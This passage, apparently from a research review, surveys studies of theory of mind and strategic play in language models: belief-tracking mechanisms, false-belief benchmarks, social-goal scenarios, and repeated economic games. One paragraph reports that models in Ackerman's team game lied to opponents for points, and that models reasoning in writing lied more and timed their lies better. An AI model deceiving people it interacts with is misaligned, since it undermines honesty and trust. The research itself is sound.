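To test the router, the researchers took activations from a prompt about a different object in a different colour and inserted them into the question. In every case, the model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, or the reverse, and it never gave the colour from the other prompt. The researchers then removed the router without inserting anything. In OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about belief fell from 96 per cent to zero, while removing random directions did almost no harm. The removal test matters because inserting activations from another prompt can make a model behave in a way it never would by that route on its own.

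A probe can read information that the obvious mechanism does not use. In one model, a probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour was Anna's belief or the fact, but the slot at that word had no effect on the choice between them.

In a companion paper, Steele and colleagues report that the same slot and router also handle counterfactual and fictional statements. A network may therefore learn to separate Anna's belief from the facts largely by learning to separate any supposition from the facts. That broader skill is useful in much more text than false-belief stories. This would help explain how prediction could produce the ability even though it improves prediction very little in the worked example.

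### Cheaper ways to predict

Training favours whatever lowers the loss, and a crude shortcut such as copying from the prompt may do this as well as an inference about belief. Steele and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model what one character thinks another believes. It was right 94 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned only one colour, but 28 per cent when it mentioned two.

Single words can also serve as cues. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models on stories that ended either with a phrase like "John thinks the wine is in the" or with John going to fetch the wine. The word "thinks" made the models more accurate when John had not seen the wine being moved and less accurate when he had. This pattern appeared during pretraining. It probably reflects ordinary usage, since people tend to say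 "thinks" when the belief may be wrong and "knows" when it is right. Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people, and its size was within the range they found across language models.

A model that learns this cue imitates people accurately, but tracking beliefs would then improve its predictions less. Suppose the cue gives the right 80–20 split in nine out of ten stories. Working out the belief then saves 0.28 bits only in the remaining tenth of stories, which amounts to one token in a million.

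OLMo 2 seems to have learned some of both. Rivière and colleagues report that, at the end of the main pretraining stage, its two better models beat chance on false beliefs when the last sentence contained a verb like "thinks" and did worse than chance without one. They also asked about the character who moved the object and so always knows where it is. The 13-billion-parameter model leaned towards the old location when the other character was mistaken, as if it had not separated what the two characters knew.

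Kouwenhoven and colleagues do not think such cues rule out genuine reasoning about beliefs, since cues and reasoning can interact. Steele and colleagues put the clauses in random order and always mentioned two colours in their tests of belief against reality, so neither copying nor recency explains those results. In the one model where they checked, a router they found using "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced".

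### Representing a mind and dealing with one

A model that represents what someone believes may still deal with that person badly, since pretraining rewards accurate prediction rather than good moves. If a buyer in a transcript falls for an obvious bluff, the model lowers its loss by predicting that. Predicting both sides may take more insight than the buyer had, but pretraining still favors a gullible reply when the model writes the buyer's next line.

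How a model uses what it has learned therefore depends on whom it is imitating. Andreas cites an example from TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer online is wrong. With the same weights each time, a model answered about 38 per cent truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and below 20 per cent after a prompt full of conspiracy theories.

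Choosing a good move also takes computation beyond reading the other person correctly. Andreas points out that planning methods often search through many branching possibilities, which a network with a fixed number of layers cannot generally do in one pass. A model can write down intermediate steps, and developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, but they do this in post-training. Even predicting another person's action seems harder than naming the belief behind it. On the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues used, GPT-4 identified a mistaken character's belief in 98 per cent of stories but predicted what the character would do in only 81 per cent.

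## What theory-of-mind tests show

Researchers have mostly tested language models' understanding of other minds with tasks psychologists designed for children, especially the false-belief task. One story that Trott and colleagues used has the same form as the Sally-Anne story. David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the correct next word is "garage". In a matching version, David is there when Marta moves the wine, so the correct word is "fridge". A fair test needs both versions, because otherwise a model that always named the original location would get full marks.

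Another common version uses a misleading container. Someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model must say what that person thinks is inside.

### The early dispute

In a study published in 2024, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave both kinds of task to 11 models. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, which *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes as comparable to the performance of six-year-olds. The models are unlikely to have memorised the stories, because a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new ones for the study (Keller and Eisenmann). Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of training on language, which is close to the inheritance claim.

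Kosinski had circulated an early version in 2023, and Tomer Ullman soon replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). Ullman removed the false belief with small changes, such as making the bag transparent so that anyone could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person expected chocolate, as if it were completing a familiar type of story with the usual ending. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Ullman took two of Kosinski's 40 tasks and wrote eight altered versions. These are enough to show that the model did not reliably track beliefs, but too few to estimate how often it failed.

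The failures may also have had less to do with beliefs than they seemed to. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out what the models were missing. Often the models failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container knows what it holds, which writers rarely explain. When the researchers stated this in the story, many of the errors disappeared.

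James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on a wider set of tests in 2024. GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection. However, many of the tests came from earlier publications, which GPT-4 had probably seen in training. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on a set of questions that Zhuang Chen and colleagues wrote from scratch. GPT-4 could also pass a standard question about what one character thinks another believes, then fail when researchers reworded the story.

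### How much the statistics of language explain

These studies don't show how much a learner can pick up from language alone, because companies disclose little about how they trained models such as GPT-4. Trott and colleagues therefore tested 41 models with publicly available weights from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families.

They used 12 stories in 16 versions each, which makes 192 passages. The versions differ in whether the character saw the object move, in whether the last sentence is about what the character thinks or where the character looks, and in which location the passage mentions first and last. Every passage names both locations twice, so a model gains nothing by counting mentions. For each passage, the researchers computed

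log odds = log p(original location) − log p(new location)

where p is the probability the model gives to each word as the continuation. A positive value means that the model favours the original location. For comparison, they had answers from 613 people, each of whom had read one passage and completed its last sentence.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always naming the same location | 50% |
| Average of the 41 models | 56.4% |
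| Best model, OLMo 2 13B | 74.5% |
| People | 82.7% |

Only 14 of the models, about a third, showed a statistically reliable difference between stories where the character saw the move and stories where the character missed it. In all 14, the difference was in the right direction.

Trott and colleagues also asked whether any model could account for people's answers. If the statistics of language fully explained human performance, knowing whether the character saw the move would not improve a prediction of people's answers based on a model's log odds for the passage. But it improved the prediction a great deal for every model. The best model's log odds explained only 26 per cent of the variation in people's answers across passages.

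Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning made a significant difference once the researchers controlled for model size, and the base version of OLMo 2 13B did about as well as its instruction-tuned versions. Models therefore seem to get most of their ability on this task from pretraining.

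On that trend, a model ten times the size of OLMo 2 13B would roughly match people. But the trend may not be very reliable. In a supplementary test, seven models with up to 72 billion parameters scored between 57.8 and 73.4 per cent, and none beat the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems, which Trott and colleagues did not test and which might well do better. The study therefore cannot show how much far larger models could learn from the same kind of material.

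The models had also read far more text than any of the people, so something else must help people learn so efficiently. Trott and colleagues mention physical experience, social interaction and inborn constraints as possible explanations. The models' inefficiency does not rule out the inheritance claim, because an inefficient learner can still reach the human level if its text holds enough information, and developers can give a model more text than a person could read in many lifetimes.

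### Predicting people and adapting to them

A false-belief question asks the model about somebody else's situation, and the answer has no consequences. Matthew Riemer and colleagues criticised this design in *Theory of mind benchmarks are broken for large language models* (2025). They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. A seller who correctly predicts that a buyer will walk away from any price over £500, but still asks for £600, has literal but not functional theory of mind. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) notes that models did much worse when they had to apply theory of mind in a repeated game.

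Ackerman built a test that requires the model to act. The model plays on a team with B, against C and D. It reads a description of people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers. It then learns that one of the players will have to name the contents of a particular container, and that a correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before that happens, the model can tell or ask a player something, which loses half a point, or pass, which loses nothing. If B has to name what is in the bag and wrongly believes it holds an apple, telling B the truth loses half a point but gains one. If B already knows what is in the bag, telling B only loses half a point. The model therefore has to work out what B believes and whether that belief is correct.

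Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to choose an action immediately, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. Several newer models matched people at judging what a teammate knew. No model did notably better than chance at judging its own knowledge when its character had left the room and an object might have moved since. When the models could reason in writing first, the best ones were almost perfect on every task, including judging their own knowledge.

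Two further experiments help explain the failures. In one, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. In the other, he kept the story but asked a simple question about what someone knew or believed instead of asking for an action. He ran both experiments on models that had at least some success without written reasoning.

| What the model must judge | Chose the right action | Chose the right action from a list of beliefs | Answered a question correctly |
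|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the teammate knows the contents | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Whether the teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7%, when asked what a mistaken teammate believes |
| Whether the model itself knows the contents | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |

The middle row is close to Riemer and colleagues' distinction. The models could nearly always say what a mistaken teammate believed and nearly always act well when given those beliefs. They often failed when they had to work out the beliefs and act on them in one step, usually by telling the teammate the answer whether or not the teammate needed it. Writing out their reasoning helped them most with not giving answers the teammate didn't need.

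The models' trouble with their own ignorance looks different, since they could not reliably report it either. One possible reason is that a written story normally includes everything the reader needs to know. In Ackerman's game, players outside the room do not learn when objects move, so a model should not assume that nothing has changed because it has received no new information. Models that wrote out their reasoning did better here when they called themselves "I" rather than "you", although some of those using "I" still claimed repeatedly to know things they could not have known.

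The game also allows lying. A player can gain half a point by misleading an opponent who would otherwise answer correctly, but not by misleading one who is already wrong. Models that reasoned in writing lied more and chose better moments to do it. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier ones, which Ackerman suggests may come from later training of the models' character. If so, a low deception score may reflect a model's disposition more than its reasoning ability.

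*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models adapt to one opponent over 150 rounds. In its inspection game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to what the player seemed to expect. The 67 people averaged 0.545 points per round and GPT-5 averaged 0.533, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-5 beat people at rock-paper-scissors.

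Older models' performance depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4.1 earned 0.371 points per round with an ordinary prompt but 0.556 when the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before making its own. DeepSeek shirked in nearly 99 per cent of rounds under the ordinary prompt, and the same change raised its earnings from 0.359 to 0.502.

A higher score in a strategic game is not always evidence of better insight into the other player. GPT-4.1 may have understood its opponent all along and only needed a reminder to use that understanding, since it predicted the employer's choices better than chance. DeepSeek and Gemini also earned more, although DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. Some of their improvement probably came from no longer making the same choice almost every time, which an adaptive employer can easily exploit.

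### Pursuing a goal among other people

*SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests models in situations closer to ordinary social life than container games and inspection games, which have clear rules and a single number to maximise. It uses 153 branching scripts, written by hand, that each give the protagonist a goal, such as escaping from a bully. At each turning point, the model picks from about two possible lines, and its choices determine whether the protagonist reaches the goal. In separate questions, the model has to pick the line that shows a particular social skill, such as persuasion. The researchers tested 19 models and 20 graduate students, in Chinese and English.

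The table gives the English results for people and for DeepSeek-R1, the model that reached its goals most often.

| Task | People, on average | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a social skill | 79.1% | 75.4% |
| Reach the goal, all scripts | 55.2% | 45.7% |
| Reach the goal by cooperating, negotiating or helping | 59.9% | 52.8% |
| Reach the goal by competing | 40.0% | 30.8% |
| Reach the goal by manipulation or open conflict | 50.0% | 26.4% |

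DeepSeek-R1 was nearly as good as the students at recognising social skills but clearly worse at reaching goals, especially when that meant harming someone's interests. Chen and colleagues then examined scripts with only one successful ending, where people had succeeded and models had failed. Where their choices differed, the models more often picked the pleasant option, even though it led to failure. The people were more willing to say something neutral or unpleasant to get what they wanted.

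Any habit the models have will look like a cause of failure if researchers look only at scripts the models failed, but Chen and colleagues found a similar preference for pleasant behaviour across all the scripts. The study does not show whether the models misjudged what would work or prioritised being pleasant over winning. The large gap on manipulation and conflict fits the second explanation, because developers train assistants to avoid harming people. But only 20 scripts were of that kind, and each student played just 14 scripts in total. The models tested are also old by now. They include GPT-4, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, but nothing later.

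*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and let them write their own replies. In one of its 5,702 scenarios, two former colleagues meet in a café. Alex has just raised money for a successful company, while Jamie is overworked at their old employer and has started to question his choices. The model writes Alex's next line, along with notes on what the characters feel, want and know. At least three human judges then compare each pair of responses without knowing which model wrote which, and explain their preference. GPT-5.1 ranked first among 15 models.

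Six of the ten most common topics in the judges' comments were about what the character did, and most of those comments were negative. Judges often complained that a reply failed to calm a conflict or settle the matter. Wang and colleagues conclude that models struggle more with acting than with understanding. This agrees with the results from SocialEval and Ackerman's quick-answer tests, but the comments alone are weak evidence. Someone reading a conversation will naturally have more to say about the reply than about notes on the characters' feelings. The study also had no human replies for comparison, so we can't tell whether people would have drawn fewer complaints. And each model wrote only one reply per scenario, so none had to deal with the other character's response.

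Some models that roughly match their competitors in mathematics and coding ranked well below them here, so social skill does not seem to come automatically with problem-solving skill. Four models also judged this kind of behaviour poorly, agreeing with the experts in only 43 to 45 per cent of cases, while individual human judges agreed in 84 per cent. This is a reason to distrust social benchmarks that use one language model to grade another. It also suggests that a model can write a decent reply more reliably than it can tell which of two replies people would prefer.

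### Whether the skill is shallow

Ullman argued that models had learned what false-belief stories look like but had no general ability to track what people know. Ordinary false-belief questions can no longer settle this, because the models Ackerman tested answered 99.7 per cent of them correctly and could have done so either by tracking beliefs or by having seen many similar stories.

Another of Ackerman's experiments separates the two explanations better. He lengthened some scenarios with irrelevant events and others with events that changed what a character knew or believed. Among models that answered without written reasoning, the irrelevant events had little consistent effect, but the belief changes reduced accuracy, as one would expect if the models were tracking beliefs and more changes made this harder. A model that only matched the general look of the story should have had no particular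 trouble with the belief changes. The evidence is only suggestive, because it covers only models that could do the basic task, but it counts against the idea that they were just repeating a memorised ending.

In Ullman's altered stories, models assumed that a character held a false belief even when the character could see the truth. Capable models still made a similar mistake in 2026 when they had to act immediately, telling a teammate something the teammate already knew. With written reasoning, the best models rarely did this. The stories are different, so this does not prove that the same models would pass Ullman's versions, but it suggests that the weakness now lies mainly in quick responses.

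A comparison with people should let models reason, since people can think before they answer. Quick responses are better for testing what pretraining alone provides, because developers train models to reason at length only later. Models often reason by copying out parts of the scenario and then going through who saw what, which produces something like the list of beliefs that Ackerman supplied in his control experiment. Since this helps, they seem to have most of the necessary knowledge already and to need somewhere to write down the intermediate results.

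Contamination can inflate models' scores, but it cannot explain why models score below people. Trott and colleagues used passages first written for a 2023 study, and some of the models may have been trained on them. If so, the true gap between those models and people is larger than the measured gap. Contamination is a more serious problem for studies that report models equaling or exceeding people on published tests, such as the one by Strachan and colleagues.

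Claims that a model has reached human level also need scrutiny, because human scores can depend on who took the test and how carefully they read. People gave the wrong answer to about one in six of Trott and colleagues' passages, perhaps because some of them read carelessly. A language model that imitated those people perfectly would make just as many errors, so one that scored higher could give a less accurate picture of how people behave. In SocialEval, the average graduate student reached the goal in 55 per cent of the English scripts, but the best student did so every time. Ackerman tested ten people recruited through online groups for AI alignment researchers. He suspects that they were cleverer and more attentive than most people, and he used their scores only to confirm that the tasks were clear and possible.

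## How language models play economic and repeated games

Behavioural economists study how people interact by having them play small games in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. The rules fit in a paragraph and every outcome has a numerical score, so researchers can give a language model a game that many people have already played and compare the results. In a repeated game, unlike a false-belief question, the model has to act on its view of the other player and then respond to what that player does.

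Researchers may mean any of three things when they report that a model plays as well as people. The model may match human averages, for example by cooperating about as often as people do. It may reason its way to choices as people do. Or it may play well, meaning it earns a lot against the players it actually meets.

### The games and how people play them

These standards can differ widely, as in the guessing game, which economists also call a beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the group's average wins. A player who expects random guesses, averaging 50, should pick 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 should pick 22, and one more step gives 15. Level-k reasoning ranks players by how many of these steps they take. Level-0 players ignore the others, level-1 players respond to level 0, level-2 players respond to level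 1, and so on. If everyone continues this reasoning indefinitely, they all pick zero, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own.

When people try to guess two thirds of a group's average guess, they stop well above the equilibrium of zero. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives an average guess of 36.7 in Nagel's original 1995 experiment, so the best guess in that group would have been about 24.5. A model that copied the average person would miss by about 12, and one that played the equilibrium would miss by about 24. In another experiment that Teo cites, frontier models guessed around 18. That is closer to 24.5 than the average person's guess, but it would be the best guess only in a group that averaged 27.

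In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used these payoffs:

| Game | Choices | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
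|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | 8 | 8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Only player 1 defects | 10 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Only player 2 defects | 0 | 10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | 5 | 5 |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both choose football | 10 | 7 |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both choose ballet | 7 | 10 |
| Battle of the Sexes | They choose differently | 0 | 0 |

A player in the prisoner's dilemma earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. In theory, players should still defect in every round if the game is repeated a fixed number of times. If both know that the tenth round is the last, neither can punish a defection in it, so both should defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, though people tend not to follow it all the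 way back to the first.

When the players don't know which round will be the last, the threat of future punishment can sustain cooperation. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that most people who cooperate in such games do so conditionally. Two common strategies are tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects and then never cooperates again.

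In a repeated Battle of the Sexes, people often take turns, football one evening and ballet the next. Turn-taking is a convention, one of several ways to coordinate, and it works only because others follow it too. With the payoffs above, it earns each player an average of 8.5 points a round.

### GPT-4 as a partner

Akata and colleagues tested five models, all now several generations old, in games of ten rounds. GPT-4 earned the most overall. In the prisoner's dilemma, they paired it with a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Over the last nine rounds, GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting, but would have earned 72 by cooperating. The program earned nothing in those rounds, so the pair's total was 90 instead of a possible 144.

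GPT-4 still defected in all ten rounds when the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect once and then always cooperate. This suggests that it had not simply failed to see that its partner wanted to cooperate. Defecting every time is the best response for a player who cares only about its own score, but it is not how a person who hopes to restore trust would play.

GPT-4 began cooperating again in the third round when told in the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, according to the first version of the study, released under the same title (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). People also forgive more readily when they know that the other player can make mistakes.

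GPT-4's play in the Battle of the Sexes is harder to defend. Its partner alternated between the two options, as people often do, starting with the one that gave GPT-4 more points. GPT-4 chose that option every time, so the two players made the same choice only in every other round. GPT-4 averaged 5 points a round instead of the 8.5 it could have had by taking turns, and its partner also scored less.

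GPT-4 failed to take turns even though it could recognize the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the other player's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round, or from the third if it read the same game as an observer. When it had to make a prediction before each of its own moves, it began to take turns from the sixth round. Models in Ackerman's team game had a similar difficulty. They could often say what a teammate believed but failed to use that information. In the 2023 version of the study, the models had to answer with a single token, so GPT-4 could not work out a reply in writing unless the researchers asked for the prediction separately.

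Akata and colleagues then had people play both games with GPT-4. When the prompt made GPT-4 predict the other player's next move before choosing its own, the pairs coordinated and cooperated more successfully, and people more often believed that their partner was human. This improvement required no change to the model's weights.

The study's overall scores for each family of games can mislead. Each score is what a model earned divided by the most it could have earned if its partner had always made the choices best for the model. GPT-4 scored 0.99 in games where one outcome is best for both players, 0.87 in prisoner's dilemmas and 0.80 in the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes. But even perfect turn-taking would score only 0.85 in the Battle of the Sexes, because each player gets its preferred outcome half the time. The round-by-round play is much stronger evidence of a failure to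 coordinate than the score.

### Finding an opponent's pattern

Rock-paper-scissors tests whether a player can work out how an opponent behaves. It is usually a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. At equilibrium, each player chooses at random with equal probabilities. A player who does this can't be exploited but doesn't exploit the opponent, so a player who wants to win consistently has to notice regularities in the opponent's moves.

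Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, compared models with 411 people from an earlier experiment. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs, or bots. A win scored three points, a tie zero and a loss minus one. The people made 129,087 choices in all. The researchers matched these conditions as closely as they could for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. Each model played every bot 20 times, making 90,000 choices.

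Some bots followed a fixed rule in 90 per cent of rounds, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Others adapted by looking for patterns in the opponent's play and choosing the move that would beat the one predicted from those patterns. A player could exploit any of the bots by working out how it chose its moves.

Against the bots with fixed rules, both Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people. Neither people nor models could exploit the most complex of these bots. People and GPT OSS 120B did little better than chance against the next two most complex, while the other three models did clearly better. The models' main advantage was that they came close to the best possible win rate much sooner, though people eventually won about as often. Both people and models generally did worse against the adaptive bots.

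GPT OSS 120B did worse than people overall, and its win rate fell as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it could not make good use of a long history. A person might forget early rounds but would be unlikely to play worse after seeing more of them.

To find out how the players differed, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the ones that score best. Each program predicted a player's next move from the game so far, and scored higher for being accurate and simple. For people and for each model, the researchers picked the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one.

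Every chosen program contained an opponent model, which is a player's internal estimate of how another player chooses moves. The opponent models differed in size:

| Player | What the program tracks about the opponent | Size of the table | Win rate compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | How often it plays each move | 3 numbers | |
| GPT OSS 120B | How often it plays each move | 3 numbers | Lower |
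| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | How often each move follows each previous move | 9 numbers | Higher |
| GPT-5.1 | The opponent's moves in still more detail | 27 numbers | Higher |

Yet Wang and colleagues class all of these players as level 1. The programs predict the opponent's moves from its past moves, without allowing for the possibility that the opponent is doing the same to them. The adaptive bots also worked this way, and beating such a bot consistently takes a level-2 player. The stronger models therefore tracked more detail than people did, but they did not reason more deeply about being predicted themselves. Humphrey's plot and counter-plot depends on that deeper reasoning, and so does an autocurriculum, where each player adapts to an opponent who is also adapting.

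A player can also win many of these games with little idea of what the opponent is doing. The programs that model people, Gemini and GPT-5.1 learn how well each move has done after each combination of moves in the previous round. A player who finds that paper tends to win after two rocks can beat a simple bot without asking why. So people may have learned the bots' habits as a set of moves that work in response, even though the human program's opponent model is tiny.

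Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, not as descriptions of what happens inside a person or a network. The human program describes the average player, and experts might need a more elaborate one. People also had to remember earlier rounds, whereas a model can use the text of the game so far. Part of the models' advantage may therefore be better memory rather than insight. All the researchers worked at Google during the study, and a Gemini model wrote the candidate programs, but the win rates do not depend on those programs.

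Even with these reservations, the newer models play much better than older ones. In a ten-round version of the game that Wang and colleagues cite, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance, and GPT-4 modelled its opponents a little but did worse than people. The newer models have also had extensive post-training, so their success doesn't show how much of the skill came from human text.

### Human averages and human reasoning

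Models can reproduce the overall level of human cooperation quite well. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models matched the patterns of cooperation in groups of people, without instructions to play particular characters. The researchers also registered predictions for versions of the games that had not yet been tried with people. These predictions are a better test than reproducing known results, because the answers could not have been in the models' training data.

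However, groups that behave very differently can have the same average. If half the players give all their money to a common fund and the other half give nothing, the average gift is the same as if everyone gave half. Researchers who want models to stand in for human subjects therefore need to compare the full distribution of models' choices with that of people's, and preferably the reasons for those choices.

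Teo did this with the Qwen 2.5 family of models, varying the number of parameters from 0.5 to 32 billion, the temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words), the wording of the prompt and two other settings, for a total of 360 combinations. In the guessing game, people's answers were spread over several levels of reasoning, but each model's answers clustered at one or two numbers. The largest model answered 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation. That number is 100 multiplied by two thirds twice, so the model may have started from the top of the range, whereas people are thought to start from the middle.

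A higher temperature only widened the cluster. Teo got closer to the human spread by pooling models with different settings. On his measure of spread, a single setting scored 0.109, the pooled group 0.179 and people 0.200. The pooled group looks more human only because he combined players that each differ from people in their own way. Its spread doesn't explain why one person picks 22 and another picks 50.

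He found a similar problem in a public goods game. Each of four players receives 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and may put any number of them into a common fund. Each token in the fund pays every player 0.4 tokens, so it returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. People typically begin by giving about half. In the data Teo used, their contributions then fell by 0.91 tokens a round, as they saw how much others were keeping. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size.

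Yet when Teo told the largest model what the others gave on average, it raised its own gift by about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token in that average, roughly as people do. He concludes that the models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for a given type of game and do not revise it as the game unfolds.

That conclusion may be too strong. The models in each group all had the same settings, and players who contribute similar amounts give each other little reason to cut back. Contributions among people may fall partly because a few of them keep everything from the start. A group that included some players who never contribute would be a fairer test of whether models revise their expectations. The study is also a working draft and covers one older family of fairly small models.

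Wang and colleagues have better evidence that capable models do not play like people. The programs they selected for the models predicted the models' moves better than the program they selected for people did, but were worse at predicting people's moves. The three models that beat people at rock-paper-scissors also resembled each other more than they resembled people. Wang and colleagues cite several other studies, including Gao and colleagues (2024), as evidence against using language models in place of people in research on decisions.

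This counts against the version of the inheritance claim in which a model acquires human social intelligence by acquiring human ways of thinking. It counts less against the version that matters when comparing text with competitive training, because a model could inherit the ability to handle other players without people's limited memory or their reluctance to think several steps ahead.

### Familiar games and changes of wording

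The prisoner's dilemma and the guessing game appear in many textbooks, usually with their solutions, so a model that seems to work out the right strategy may be recalling it. Akata and colleagues avoided the games' names and labelled the options with arbitrary letters, but the payoffs remain easy to recognise.

Teo looked for signs of recall in the public goods game. In theory, a group can sustain cooperation if there is always a chance of another round, but not if everyone knows when the game will end. The largest instruction-tuned model gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens a round when the end was uncertain. But when the prompt said that a round was the last, the model kept giving its usual amount at all but one temperature. A player who understood why the ending matters should have given less in that round. The model seems to have learned that long games call for cooperation without learning why.

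Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models in which the larger ones defected in the last round of a fixed-length game. He suggests that they may be capable enough to reason backwards from the end. However, textbooks also describe last-round defection, so this behaviour doesn't prove that the models reasoned backwards.

Good play in rock-paper-scissors against an unknown bot is harder to explain by recall. A model may have read that good players look for patterns, and may even have read about these particular bots, but it still has to work out from the moves which bot it is facing. The inheritance claim depends on this kind of transfer, where general knowledge from text helps a model deal with an opponent it has never met.

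A player who understands a game should also be unaffected by changes in wording that leave the game the same. Akata and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 by changing the letters and order of the options, and whether the payoffs were points, dollars or coins. GPT-4 mostly passed, in that it made the same mistakes across versions. It did not take turns in any version of the Battle of the Sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, it and the partner that had defected once rarely both cooperated, except in two of the versions with coins, for no obvious reason.

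One of Teo's smaller models was far less stable under quantisation, which developers often use to save memory by storing a model's weights with less precision. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 in the guessing game with four bits per weight, and about 44.5 with eight. The first answer alone might suggest that the model had found the equilibrium, but the compression had probably just damaged the model.

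Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese. They multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10, which doesn't change the players' best choices. They report that the size of the payoffs affected how much the models cooperated, and that the language sometimes mattered as much as which model was playing. These findings need checking, because the paper's payoff tables and text are inconsistent about which option means cooperating.

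People also respond to how an experimenter describes a game, so a model that is sensitive to wording has not necessarily misunderstood the game. Teo found that when the prompt made the public goods game sound competitive, his larger models gave less, as one would expect, while the smaller ones gave more, so the larger models may have been reacting to what the words meant.

### Playing with people

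Unlike bots, people can make promises and may wonder whether their partner is a machine. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people each play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with either GPT-5.2 or another person. Participants knew whether their partner was an AI. If both players cooperated, each earned 30 points, and if both defected, each earned 17. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. After every round, the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing, so nobody knew when it would end.

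| Partner | Chance to chat | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 83% |
| Another person | Before every round | 69% |

One conversation raised people's rate of cooperation with GPT-5.2 from 49 to 84 per cent, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85 per cent. GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating in about 90 per cent of games or more in every condition. When cooperation broke down without chat, the person had defected first in 99.6 per cent of cases.

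People cooperated about eight percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, but this gap was of borderline statistical significance and was no longer clear in the last three games. The comparison is also weaker because the two groups played at different universities and had different amounts of time to chat (40 seconds with another person, 120 seconds with GPT-5.2). Nobody played another person without chat, so the experiment can't show whether chatting increases cooperation more with a machine or with a human.

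When players could chat before every round, tit-for-tat best described about 40 per cent of the people paired with a human and none of those paired with GPT-5.2. About 40 per cent of those paired with GPT-5.2 seemed to cooperate unconditionally. But the two strategies look the same when a partner never defects, and fewer than one round in six with GPT-5.2 followed a defection. Some of the people who seemed to cooperate unconditionally might have retaliated if GPT-5.2 had defected.

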